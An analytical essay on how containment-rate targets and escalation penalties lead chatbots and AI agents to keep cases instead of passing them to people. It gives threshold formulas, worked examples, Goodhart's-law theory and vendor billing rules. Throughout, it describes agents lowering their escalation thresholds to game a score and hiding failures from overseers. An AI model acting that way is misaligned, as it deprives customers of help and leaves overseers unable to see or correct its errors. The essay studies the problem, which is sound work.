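# Targets for avoiding escalation and their effect on human oversight of AI agents

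## Containment rates and oversight by exception

A containment rate is the share of cases that an automated system handles without passing them to a person. Companies use it to judge customer-service chatbots and automated phone menus, and often set a target for it because contained cases take up no employee time. Critics of such targets argue that the rate counts failures together with successes, and that pressure to raise it hides failures from the people whose job is to notice them. The argument also applies to AI agents that write software or process insurance claims, and to systems that monitor other software for problems. These systems also handle most cases alone and pass a few to a person, who learns about the rest mainly from those few.

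In a hypothetical example, a customer finds that a shop has charged her twice and reports it to the chatbot on the shop's website. The chatbot sends her a link to an article about payment methods. She explains again and gets the same link. She asks to talk to someone, but the software doesn't recognise the request and returns her to the opening menu. She closes the window, the session times out, and the log shows no transfer to an employee. Under the usual definition this conversation was contained, and it raises the month's containment rate as much as one in which the chatbot found the second charge and refunded it.

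People who sell and test chatbots describe the same thing. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, a page from a contact-centre software company, lists customers who are stuck in a loop of misunderstanding or whose plea for help the chatbot does not understand. Gulati (2026), in *Containment Rate*, an article for the testing company Cekura, notes that a customer who closes the browser tab leaves the same log entry as one who got an answer.

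### Containment, deflection and resolution

The chatbot in this example is the *automated layer*, meaning whatever handles cases first and determines which ones reach a person. Passing a case to a person is *escalation*, which some companies call handoff or transfer. A *contained case* is one that ends without escalation, whether or not the customer's problem was solved, and the containment rate is the share of all cases that are contained. If 8,400 of a chat channel's 12,000 conversations in a month end without escalation, the rate is 70%.

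*Resolution* means the problem was solved. *Deflection* is a looser word. Gulati uses it for contacts that never reached a person through any channel, so a customer who leaves the chatbot and then phones an employee counts as contained in the chat but not as deflected. Calabrio, like many companies, treats deflection and containment as synonyms.

| How the case ends | Contained | Deflected | Resolved |
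|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solves the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot gives a wrong answer and the customer believes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer gives up and does nothing more | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer gives up, then phones an employee | Yes | No | Depends on the employee |
| The chatbot passes the customer to an employee | No | No | Depends on the employee |

Vendors define containment rate differently. Auralis' glossary entry, *Containment rate*, excludes abandoned conversations and counts a case as contained only if the automated system met the customer's need. Lorikeet's entry, *Containment Rate*, also counts customers who gave up or left after several failed attempts. Two companies can therefore report the same percentage but mean different things. This section concerns the wider definition, because a company can compute it from transfer records alone,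 without finding out what happened to the customer.

A *hidden failure* is a contained case that the automated layer handled wrongly and that no one responsible has noticed. The double-charged customer's case is one, at least until she phones or disputes the payment with her bank.

### From phone menus to chatbots

Containment rate predates chatbots, and Wonderchat's *Containment Rate* traces it to contact centres, which used it for calls that an interactive voice response system (a recorded menu that callers answer by voice or keypad) completed without an employee. The US Postal Service has run such a system since 1996, and *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), a report by its internal watchdog, the USPS Office of Inspector General, describes in unusual detail how the rate behaves.

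The Postal Service's phone line took more than 90 million calls in fiscal 2020. The Postal Service aimed to contain 80% of calls, and the rate rose from 62% in fiscal 2018 to 78% in the period from October 2020 to May 2021. The financial motive was clear, since an employee spent about seven and a half minutes on a package-tracking call, at a cost of roughly $5.91 in pay. The Inspector General estimated that containing nearly 12 million of these calls in fiscal 2020 saved close to $69 million.

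The Postal Service counted every call that did not reach an employee as successfully contained, including calls in which the customer hung up before getting any help. The Inspector General concluded that the agency was overstating its containment rate, but could not say by how much. The system recorded whether callers stayed on the line for a closing thank-you message, and in most contained calls they hung up before it. But those callers included both people who had received the information they needed, such as a delivery date, and people who had given up on the menu.

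The agency's customer survey is also inconclusive. Nearly four in ten respondents in fiscal 2020 reported that the system had not resolved their issue. But the agency offered the survey to callers who had completed a path through the menu, which leaves out many who gave up halfway, and only about 694,000 people filled it in. Dissatisfied callers may also have been more likely to respond. The figure is good evidence that containment on this line did not reliably mean resolution, but it is a poor measure of how often the two differed. The share of respondents who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% to 57% in the year to fiscal 2020, so the rise in containment over the same period cannot have come from frustrated callers alone.

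In the same review, the Inspector General treated low containment as a good sign for calls that needed specialist help, such as those for the Postal Inspection Service, because those callers were reaching someone who could help them. Containment rates for these calls were often below 5%. Yet the review also called it essential for the Postal Service to maximise its containment rate, given the cost of transferred calls. It recommended reporting completed contained calls and abandoned calls separately, and the Postal Service agreed.

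Companies also applied the measure to chatbots, where it is harder to use because a chat, unlike a phone call, has no definite end until the company picks a timeout. Wonderchat points out that a customer may leave the chatbot and open an email ticket hours later, so the chat looks contained even though an employee has to handle the problem. Companies still adopted the measure more widely. Calabrio cites surveys by the software company Salesforce in which the share of companies reporting on case deflection rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022.

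Estimates of how many contained chats are failures mostly come from companies with something to sell. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article for the chatbot company Ada, reports a claim by a competitor, Simplr, that in up to 20% of "contained tickets" the customer left because the chatbot was no help. That figure is an upper limit based on Simplr's own data. Ada promotes a different measure, the automated resolution rate, in which software rates each conversation for safety, accuracy and relevance. This is closer to measuring resolution than counting chats that weren't transferred to a human, but a conversation can pass all of these checks without fixing the customer's problem, such as a duplicate charge on their card.

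Gulati compares the 70% to 90% containment rates in vendor marketing with a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 14% of issues were fully resolved in self-service, and treats the difference as the size of the problem. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gartner asked about self-service in general, while a containment rate describes the sessions in one channel. A customer who moves from a website to a phone call has also not necessarily experienced a failure that went unnoticed.

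### Oversight by exception

When the employees behind a chatbot and their managers review only the cases it passes to them, they practise *oversight by exception*. They also infer how the other cases are going from the number and kind that arrive. A sudden run of complaints about double charges suggests a fault in the payment system, and a quiet week suggests that things are in order. Large organisations have long worked this way. In the paper discussed below, Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

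*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gives an economic model of why this arrangement makes sense. When it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem, it is efficient for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, try each problem first, and pass what they cannot solve to specialists. The specialists' scarce time then goes to the cases that need it.

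Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put AI agents into a later version of this model. Each problem has a difficulty *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a worker with knowledge *z* solves it if *z* exceeds *x*. The worker therefore solves a share *z* of problems and asks a "solver" for help with the remaining 1 − *z*. Every request takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can then support *n* workers, where

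*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

Suppose each request takes a tenth of the solver's time. If workers solve 80% of problems, one solver can support 50 of them. If they solve 90%, one solver can support 100. Halving the escalation rate doubles the number of workers each solver can support, which is the economic case for containment. In one of the arrangements that Ide and Talamàs study, all the workers are AI agents and the solver is a human. They expect human time to be the scarce resource in that arrangement, since firms can run many copies of an AI model but cannot copy the human solver.

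The model also shows that oversight by exception relies on two assumptions. The first is that workers never mistake a wrong answer for a right one, so a worker who cannot solve a problem produces nothing and can ask for help. The second is that everyone's knowledge is perfectly observable. Under these conditions the rate of requests is exactly 1 − *z*, and a supervisor could work out how competent the workers were just by counting requests. A chatbot violates the first assumption whenever it gives a confident wrong answer. Suppose its knowledge stays at 0.8 while some pressure cuts its requests from 20 to 10 per hundred problems. The supervisor would see the same number of requests as if its knowledge had risen to 0.9, but ten unsolved problems in every hundred would no longer reach her.

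A second simplification is the single scale of knowledge, on which the solver can do everything the worker can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, solving a problem requires meeting two separate demands, so an AI system and a person may each solve problems that the other cannot. Hierarchies then gain new uses, including combining human and AI knowledge on problems that neither could solve alone. However, the cases that reach an overseer are no longer simply the hard ones. The automated layer may fail on something that any employee would find easy, and skill at handling the escalated cases is little indication of how well the rest were handled.

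### Goodhart's law

A number that describes a system well can stop doing so once someone uses it to steer the system. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to controlling money and credit, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience as troublesome. Central banks in several countries were then starting to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen.

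*Goodhart's law* (2018) is a first-person account in Goodhart's voice that a central banking blog reposted without giving its origin. It describes how he told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which he meant as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997; online 2009), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

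In Goodhart's account, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it may tolerate manipulation they can see because they want to report success. Both can happen in customer service. A team can raise its containment rate by teaching the chatbot to solve more problems or by making the option to reach an employee harder to find, and a manager whose bonus depends on the rate has little reason to ask how the team raised it.

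Goodhart described a tendency but did not quantify how far a measure will drift. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a formal version for AI agents. They assume that an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, that its evaluation covers only some of them, and that evaluation influences what it does. Let *w* be the true importance of an aspect, *r* the weight it gets in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as though an evaluated aspect had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unevaluated aspect only (1 − λ)*w*. They prove that unevaluated aspects never get more effort than they should and in general get less.

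For example, suppose avoiding needless transfers and solving the problem matter equally (*w* = 1 for both), the evaluation covers only transfers (*r* = 1), and λ is one half. The agent's effective weights are then 1 for avoiding transfers and 0.5 for solving the problem. If the return on effort follows a square-root curve, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly. The theorem holds even if no one has bad intent, but only when λ is above zero. A containment rate shown on a dashboard doesn't distort the agent's effort if no one uses it to train, configure or buy the chatbot.

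### The claim in four steps

The case against containment targets combines Goodhart's law with oversight by exception. It runs in four steps:

1. **The automated layer chooses what people see.** Cases reach a person only if the layer escalates them. This fails to the extent that people have another way in, such as a phone number that bypasses the chatbot or a habit of reading conversations that the chatbot did not pass on.
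2. **Someone scores the layer on showing them little.** A target, a price or a training reward puts a cost on escalation beyond the real cost of the person's time. Such an extra cost is an *escalation penalty*. A containment target is the most visible kind, and a vendor's fee for each resolved conversation can have a similar effect.
3. **The failures that the layer keeps do not surface by themselves.** The customer does not complain, or complains where nobody connects it with the chatbot. A crashed program or a bounced payment, by contrast, announces itself.
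4. **So people lose both the cases and the warning.** They cannot correct the failures they never see, and the queue that should have grown as the layer got worse stays short, or shrinks.

The conclusion in step four depends on the first three steps, each of which can hold for one system and fail for another. A parcel-tracking chatbot, whose customers find out within days whether its answer was right, may satisfy the first two steps but not the third. A step can also hold in part. If one in five wronged customers complains, the overseers don't see most of the cases but may still be warned that something is wrong.

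## Working out what an escalation penalty does to an agent's decisions

An automated layer that can estimate its own chance of being right has to weigh the harm from a mistake against the use of a person's time in every case. An escalation penalty adds weight to the second. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for this comparison in AI agents, which can be used to calculate which cases a penalty keeps away from people and the resulting loss.

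### The cost-minimising threshold

In their model, an agent has an answer to a case and must either act on it or escalate. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. Escalating costs *c_l*, the price of the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and *c_w* if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*.

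The *escalation threshold* is 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*. If a person's time costs $5 (*c_l*) and an error costs $20 (*c_w*), the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimises expected cost if the agent's estimates are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it rates at 80% turn out right. They also define the person's answer as correct.

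*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version of this rule that Chow published in 1970, for classifiers that may decline to answer. According to the paper, the classifier doesn't need an exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

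Now suppose that a score adds a penalty *L* to every escalation. A layer that minimises what the score charges it will compare *c_l* + *L* with the expected cost of an error, and its threshold falls to

1 − (*c_l* + *L*) / *c_w*.

When errors cost $20, each dollar of penalty lowers the threshold by five percentage points, so a $3 penalty takes it from 75% to 60%.

The score may also undercharge for errors, because it misses those that customers never report or that nobody traces to the chatbot. If the score charges the layer for only a share *f* of its errors, an error costs the layer *f* × *c_w* on average, and the threshold becomes

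1 − (*c_l* + *L*) / (*f* × *c_w*).

With *f* at 0.2 and no penalty, an error costs the layer $4 on average and an escalation costs it $5. The threshold is below zero, so the layer does best by keeping even a case it is certain to get wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju don't consider penalties or uncharged errors, but both formulas follow from their inequality once the charges change.

Their second theorem shows that if an agent overestimates its chance of being right by a fixed amount, its effective threshold falls by the same amount. A $3 penalty on $20 errors therefore has the same effect on escalations as 15 points of overconfidence. The two effects add up, so an agent with both escalates only when its actual chance of being right is below 45%. Real models differ widely in the thresholds they apply, even without a penalty.

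### An example with 100,000 cases

Suppose a company's chatbot receives 100,000 cases and its estimates are calibrated. The figures below are invented. The last column is the chance of an error multiplied by $20.

| Cases | Chance that the layer is right | Failures if the layer keeps them all | Average error cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 98% | 1,000 | $0.40 |
| 20,000 | 90% | 2,000 | $2 |
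| 15,000 | 80% | 3,000 | $4 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 3,500 | $7 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 3,000 | $12 |

If the layer kept every case, it would get 12,500 wrong, which we call the *failure-bound* cases. We assume that people handle each escalated case correctly at a cost of $5, so it pays to escalate the 15,000 cases in the bottom two rows and keep the rest.

The next table compares this policy with the policies that result from a $3 penalty and from undercharging for errors. The company's costs are $5 per escalation and $20 per error, whatever the score charges. These costs exclude the penalty, which is only an entry in the score.

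| What the score charges | Threshold | Escalations | Containment rate | Failures among contained cases | Failure-bound cases that people see | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per escalation, $20 for every error | 75% | 15,000 | 85% | 6,000 | 52% | $195,000 |
| $8 per escalation, $20 for every error | 60% | 5,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 24% | $215,000 |
| $5 per escalation, $20 for one error in five | Below zero | 0 | 100% | 12,500 | 0% | $250,000 |

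With the $3 penalty, the layer stops escalating the 10,000 cases that have a 65% chance of success. Each would have cost $5 to escalate but costs $7 on average in errors when the layer keeps it, which accounts for the extra $20,000. The $20 price of an error may simply be a number in the layer's settings, so the layer can apply it in full without anyone finding its mistakes. The 6,000 failures without a penalty and the 9,500 with one are therefore all hidden unless customers complain. When the score charges for only one error in five, someone has presumably found those errors, which leaves 10,000 of the 12,500 failures hidden.

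An escalation penalty and uncounted errors together reduce escalation more than either does alone. If the score counts only five of every eight errors and adds no penalty, the threshold is 60%, the same as with the $3 penalty alone, and the agent still escalates the 5,000 worst cases to people. With both, the threshold drops to 36% and the agent escalates none.

A small escalation penalty can keep people from seeing thousands of cases while adding little to the company's total costs, so a manager who looks only at those costs could miss its effect. Suppose there are 1,000 cases at each percentage point near the threshold. With a $1 penalty, the agent withholds 5,000 cases, which costs the company only $2,500 because acting and escalating cost almost the same for cases just below the threshold. With a $2 penalty, it withholds 10,000 cases, which costs $10,000. For small penalties, the number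 of withheld cases grows in proportion to the penalty, while the money lost grows with its square.

### Why this is a Goodhart failure

Under the penalty, the layer answers every case exactly as well as before, but its containment rate rises from 85% to 95%, and the share of contained cases that fail rises from 7% to 10%. The layer would be charged $240,000 at the old 75% threshold and $230,000 at 60%. Lowering the threshold therefore improves its score by $10,000 but costs the company $20,000.

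Economists worked out the general problem for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be.

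In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases, the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all effort into speed, so a fixed fee is better. This result assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and that the tasks compete for attention. If effort on one task makes effort on the other easier, their formula gives a stronger reward for the measured task.

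Containment may or may not meet that condition. If a developer has months to improve a chatbot, the best way to contain more cases may be to solve more of them, and a reward for containment then encourages that improvement. But a chatbot already in use, as in the example above, has a fixed level of skill, so it can contain more cases only by keeping ones it would otherwise escalate.

Wang and Huang's version for AI agents, in which effort shifts away from whatever the evaluation leaves out, adds a reason to expect this to get worse as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds an aspect of quality to check, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passed the right output from one to the other. If every pair counts, an agent with 10 tools has 55 aspects to check and one with 20 tools has 210. Checking three aspects per tool would then cover 55%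 of the first agent's aspects and 29% of the second's. The conclusion assumes that a fixed proportion of pairs matter, which Wang and Huang justify by analogy with software engineering and do not measure. Coverage is also not the same as *f*, although a mistake in an aspect that nobody checks is unlikely to appear in the score.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. They distinguish four kinds, and containment targets can produce all of them:

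- **Regressional.** Choosing the option with the highest score also selects for whatever noise raised the score. A company that tries ten chatbots and buys the one with the highest containment rate may be buying the one whose trial happened to attract impatient customers. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any imperfect measure.
- **Extremal.** The relationship between measure and goal differs at extreme values. In the example, the layer gets only 2% of the first 50,000 cases wrong, but it fails on 35% of the cases that take containment from 85% to 95%, and on 60% of those that take it to 100%.
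- **Causal.** The people who set the measure act on it directly and break its link with the goal, for example by taking the phone number off the website. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims responds to the measure. This includes the "cobra effect", after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

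The $3 penalty is closest to the cobra effect. The company sets an incentive to get more cases solved without staff, and the layer responds in a way the company did not intend. Even a rule that compares two numbers can do this, with no intent to deceive. The penalty also pushes containment into the range where the extremal effect appears. In practice these effects overlap, but they call for different responses. Removing the penalty stops the layer from lowering its threshold, but it doesn't help a buyer who chose the wrong chatbot because of a noisy trial.

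El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between measure and goal, that is, how common very large differences are.

The example is a case of the strong form. Escalating everything would cost the company $500,000. Containing the easiest 50,000 cases lowers the cost to $270,000. It reaches its minimum of $195,000 at 85% containment, then rises with every further case contained. A target of 85% would be harmless here, but choosing it would require already knowing the layer's accuracy on each group. It would also stop being right as soon as the mix of cases changed.

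### What people lose besides the cases

Escalated cases bring *corrections*, because a person's answer shows whether the layer's answer was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model gives each answer a confidence level. The system learns how accurate the answers at each level are only from the cases it sends to an expert. If its early estimate for a level is too high, it stops sending those cases and so stops receiving the answers that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, it keeps sending them, and the expert's answers correct it.

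A penalty lowers the layer's threshold for keeping cases, which makes it more likely to stop escalating cases it often gets wrong. Suppose the layer doesn't know its accuracy on some type of case, so it escalates the first ten and compares the share it got right with its threshold. If its true accuracy is 40%, it has about a 1% chance of getting at least eight right, enough to pass a 75% threshold, and about a 17% chance of getting at least six right, enough to pass a 60% threshold. Once it passes, it keeps every case of this type and receives no further corrections.

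The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose avoids the trap by acting on a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy. It starts by assuming zero accuracy at every confidence level and becomes less cautious only as expert answers come in. It therefore escalates more at first than its costs on those cases alone would justify, and a score that penalises escalation would count those early escalations against it.

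People also lose practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to people who oversee AI agents, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) predicts the same for people who intervene only in complex edge cases or critical failures. In the example, the penalty cuts the cases people handle from 15,000 to 5,000. Those 5,000 all come from the group where the layer does worst, so people stop seeing the moderately difficult ones.

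It is uncertain how much skill employees would lose if an agent stopped escalating cases to them. In the most discussed field evidence, which comes from colonoscopy, experienced doctors' rate of finding adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI assistance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as a single contested observational study and notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of assistance. It considers aviation the best-established example. Automation there left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs. Neither example closely matches an employee who never receives the case, because the doctors went on performing colonoscopies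 and pilots remain in the cockpit.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers lose skill when they are less involved in the work. The firm chooses how much work to route through a person, including how often the AI escalates. More involvement lowers output now, because the AI is better at the task, but preserves skill for when the AI fails. The paper finds that involvement can be most worthwhile when the AI is moderately reliable, since a worker doesn't need to stay ready to take over from a system that never fails. Such a firm has a reason to escalate some cases that the threshold formula would leave to the AI, because the formula counts only the costs of the case at hand.

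With the penalty in place, the queue also gives people a distorted picture of where the layer fails. In the example, the cases with a 65% chance of success produce 3,500 failures, more than any other group, but none of these cases reaches a person. A manager who plans improvements from the queue would work on the 40% group, which produces 3,000 failures, and would see no sign of the larger problem.

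A lower escalation threshold can also remove the warning that the layer has got worse. Suppose a software update lowers the layer's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the group of 15,000 cases. At a threshold of 75%, all of them go to people, and the queue visibly doubles from 15,000 to 30,000. At a threshold of 60%, the layer keeps them and the queue stays at 5,000, even though failures in the group rise from 3,000 to 4,500.

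This assumes that the layer notices its own decline. If it doesn't, the warning fails even without a penalty. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) simulates a small model that passes tasks to a stronger one when it estimates that it is likely to fail. Making 30% of the failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones reduced overall accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. The simulation uses invented data and describes handover between models, but the same mechanism applies to any layer that escalates based on its own confidence. Changing the threshold would not catch failures that the layer is sure are successes.

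### The objection that staff time is a real cost

People who run a support line can fairly reply that someone has to pay for the person's time, and that a layer that ignored this would escalate everything. The threshold formula supports this. If a score deducts exactly *c_l* for each escalation and *c_w* for each error, the layer minimises the same total cost as the company, so the score does not distort its decisions. In the example, such a score still leaves 6,000 hidden failures, because sending those cases to people would cost more than it saves. Hidden failures alone therefore don't prove that anyone has penalised escalation.

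An escalation can also cost more than the employee's pay, because the case joins a queue and delays everyone behind it. Saketos and colleagues replace the fixed price of a person's time with the marginal cost of one more escalation, including the expected delay to later cases. Their threshold has the same form but depends on the length of the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies the same principle to employees who review AI drafts, and sets the price of their attention equal to the waiting that one more unit of demand creates. If each escalation in the example caused $3 worth of delay to other customers, the true cost would be $8, and the layer would be right to keep the cases with a 65% chance of success. On a quiet day with no queue, the same $3 charge would be a penalty.

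If the person who receives a case is right with probability *q* instead of always, Shaikh's analysis gives a threshold of *q* − *c_l* / *c_w* for the final decision. With people right 90% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 75% to 65%, and the 10,000 cases that the $3 penalty stops the agent from escalating cost the company the same whether the agent or a person handles them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that reviewers become less reliable as they handle more escalations, so each escalation makes the others a little less useful. Under that assumption, a company could escalate fewer cases and get better decisions. The price of an escalation should include this effect along with pay and delay, but a company would have to measure how large the effect is.

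A penalty can also correct a layer that is too cautious. A layer that underestimates its accuracy by 15 points escalates when its true accuracy is below 90% instead of 75%. In the example, this leads to 30,000 escalations and costs $210,000. A $3 penalty would restore the right decisions, but choosing that penalty requires measuring the layer's accuracy, and that measurement could be used to correct the estimate directly.

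Charging for every error is harder than charging for staff time, because a company knows how many cases its employees handled and does not know how many its chatbot got wrong. It may also count only its own losses, such as refunds, and leave out what the customer lost. Undercharging for errors has the same effect on the threshold as a penalty of

*c_l* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

In the example, a score that charges for only half of all errors has an implicit penalty of $5 per escalation, as much as the employee's time costs. If it charges for one error in five, the implicit penalty is $20. A company with no containment target and no explicit escalation penalty could therefore discourage escalation more strongly than the company with the $3 penalty. It could correct for this by multiplying the charge for each error it finds by 1 / *f*, but only if those errors are typical of the rest and it has an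 estimate of *f*, which it can get by checking a random sample of contained cases.

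## Finding where a system penalises escalation

A company can penalise escalation without setting a containment target. The penalty can be in the chatbot vendor's contract, the figures on a manager's dashboard, the rules that decide when a conversation goes to an employee, or the score that developers use to train and test the software. Someone looking for a penalty can check these in that order, starting with documents the company already holds and ending with the training score, which often only the vendor has.

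| Place | What to ask for | Sign of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor contract | The definition of a case the vendor charges for | The vendor earns a fee when a customer gives up and nothing when an employee takes over |
| Manager's dashboard | The formula for the headline rate, and any bonus or contract renewal that depends on it | Customers who give up raise the rate |
| Routing rules and instructions | The conditions for a transfer | The software can refuse or delay a transfer that the customer wants |
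| Training or test score | The marks for each kind of response | A justified transfer earns no more than a wrong answer |

### Vendor contracts

Several vendors charge for each case that their software resolves alone, and they usually earn nothing when an employee has to take over. How far this discourages escalation depends on what the contract counts as a resolution. The hardest case to classify is one in which the customer gets an answer and leaves without replying.

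Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents that was called Intercom until 2026, charges $0.99 for each resolution. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when the customer does not write again within 24 hours of the last answer, which it calls an assumed resolution. Fin says it charges even when a frustrated customer leaves. It does not charge when the customer asks for a person, when the software detects frustration and hands over the conversation, or when the customer ignores a clarifying question. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin removes the charge. As written, this policy does not cover a customer who phones instead.

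Salesforce introduced a similar price for its Help Agent in July 2026 and told buyers that it would not charge if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". The detailed rule, which Martin reports in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* from an interview with Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president at Salesforce, is narrower than that promise. The company charges $2 if the conversation has at least two turns, the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative, and either no employee had to take over or the last feedback was explicitly positive. A customer who gives no feedback and lets the session expire, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call, counts as resolved, so a buyer can still be charged when a customer leaves unhappy without saying so. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce cannot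 see why customers close a tab or what they do next. Salesforce plans to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce plans to acquire Fin agentic customer service AI*, so the two rules may soon belong to one company.

Since 18 May 2026 Zendesk has charged only for "verified" resolutions. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the software satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail this check, which it calls "contained" resolutions, or for those an employee had to finish. This removes the fee for some customers who gave up, but the model's judgement is based only on the text. *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* (Marshall, 2025), an article by a Zendesk executive, criticises rivals for counting a chat in which a customer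 asks about a refund and learns only that refunds take five to seven business days. That customer has no reason to write again within 72 hours, even if the refund never comes, so Zendesk would also charge for the chat unless the language model detected that the reply hadn't resolved the request.

Sierra, another vendor, agrees the criteria for a paid outcome with each client. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra does not charge for unresolved or escalated conversations "in most cases". The document does not cover customers who simply leave, so a buyer would have to check the contract to see whether Sierra charges for them.

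A lack of response from the company's own staff can also count as a resolution. Under an earlier Zendesk rule, an automatic reply triggered by its ticket-sorting software counted as a resolution if neither the customer nor an employee publicly replied within 72 hours. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a client complained that the system had tagged tickets as resolved while employees still had to handle them. In the client's test of roughly 100 real tickets, about 30% were not resolved automatically. The client pointed out that its staff might well take longer than 72 hours to respond in peak season, so a backlog would have made the software look more successful. This is one client's test of one feature, and Zendesk has since stopped charging for those replies.

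### One invoice, worked both ways

Suppose a shop using Fin has 1,000 conversations in a month and no billable outcomes other than resolutions. The base plan costs $49 and includes 50 resolutions. The table compares Fin's rule with a hypothetical stricter one that counts a conversation as resolved only if the customer confirms it.

| How the conversation ends | Conversations | Charged under Fin's rule | Charged if only confirmation counts |
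|---|---|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The customer leaves after an answer | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The customer ignores a clarifying question | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| An employee takes over | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Invoice** | | **$692.50** | **$296.50** |

The 400 silent customers account for the whole $396 difference between the two invoices. Neither invoice is likely to be right. If 100 of those customers gave up and 300 had what they needed, a bill for solved problems alone would be $593.50. The shop would then pay $99 too much under Fin's rule and $297 too little under the stricter one. People who get what they came for often leave without saying so, which is a fair argument for counting at least some silence as success.

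The shop also has little reason to dispute the extra $99, because passing those 100 customers to employees at $5 each would have cost it $500. The invoice therefore suits both the shop and the vendor. The harm falls on customers, or on the shop later if they dispute a payment or stop buying.

The vendor's incentive is stronger than these sums suggest. The vendor earns $0.99 when the software answers and the customer asks for nothing more, and nothing when the software escalates, so the fee alone always favours answering, however poor the answer is likely to be. Take the 5,000 hardest cases in the earlier example of 100,000, where the layer has a 40% chance of being right, and suppose that half of the customers who get a wrong answer ask for nothing more. The vendor would collect a fee on 70% of these cases, or about $3,465. Having the layer answer them instead of escalating would cost the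 company $35,000 more in errors than it saved in staff time, before counting the fee.

A check like Zendesk's reduces what a vendor earns from bad answers but never makes the vendor lose money on them. Other things restrain a vendor, such as the risk of losing the client and the client's power to write escalation rules. Fin's software hands over by default when a customer asks for a person or shows frustration, and Fin advises clients to add rules that make it hand over sooner, although Fin loses a fee on each such handover. The contracts give vendors an incentive to avoid escalation, but finding out whether vendors act on it would require running the same chatbot on comparable cases under different fees.

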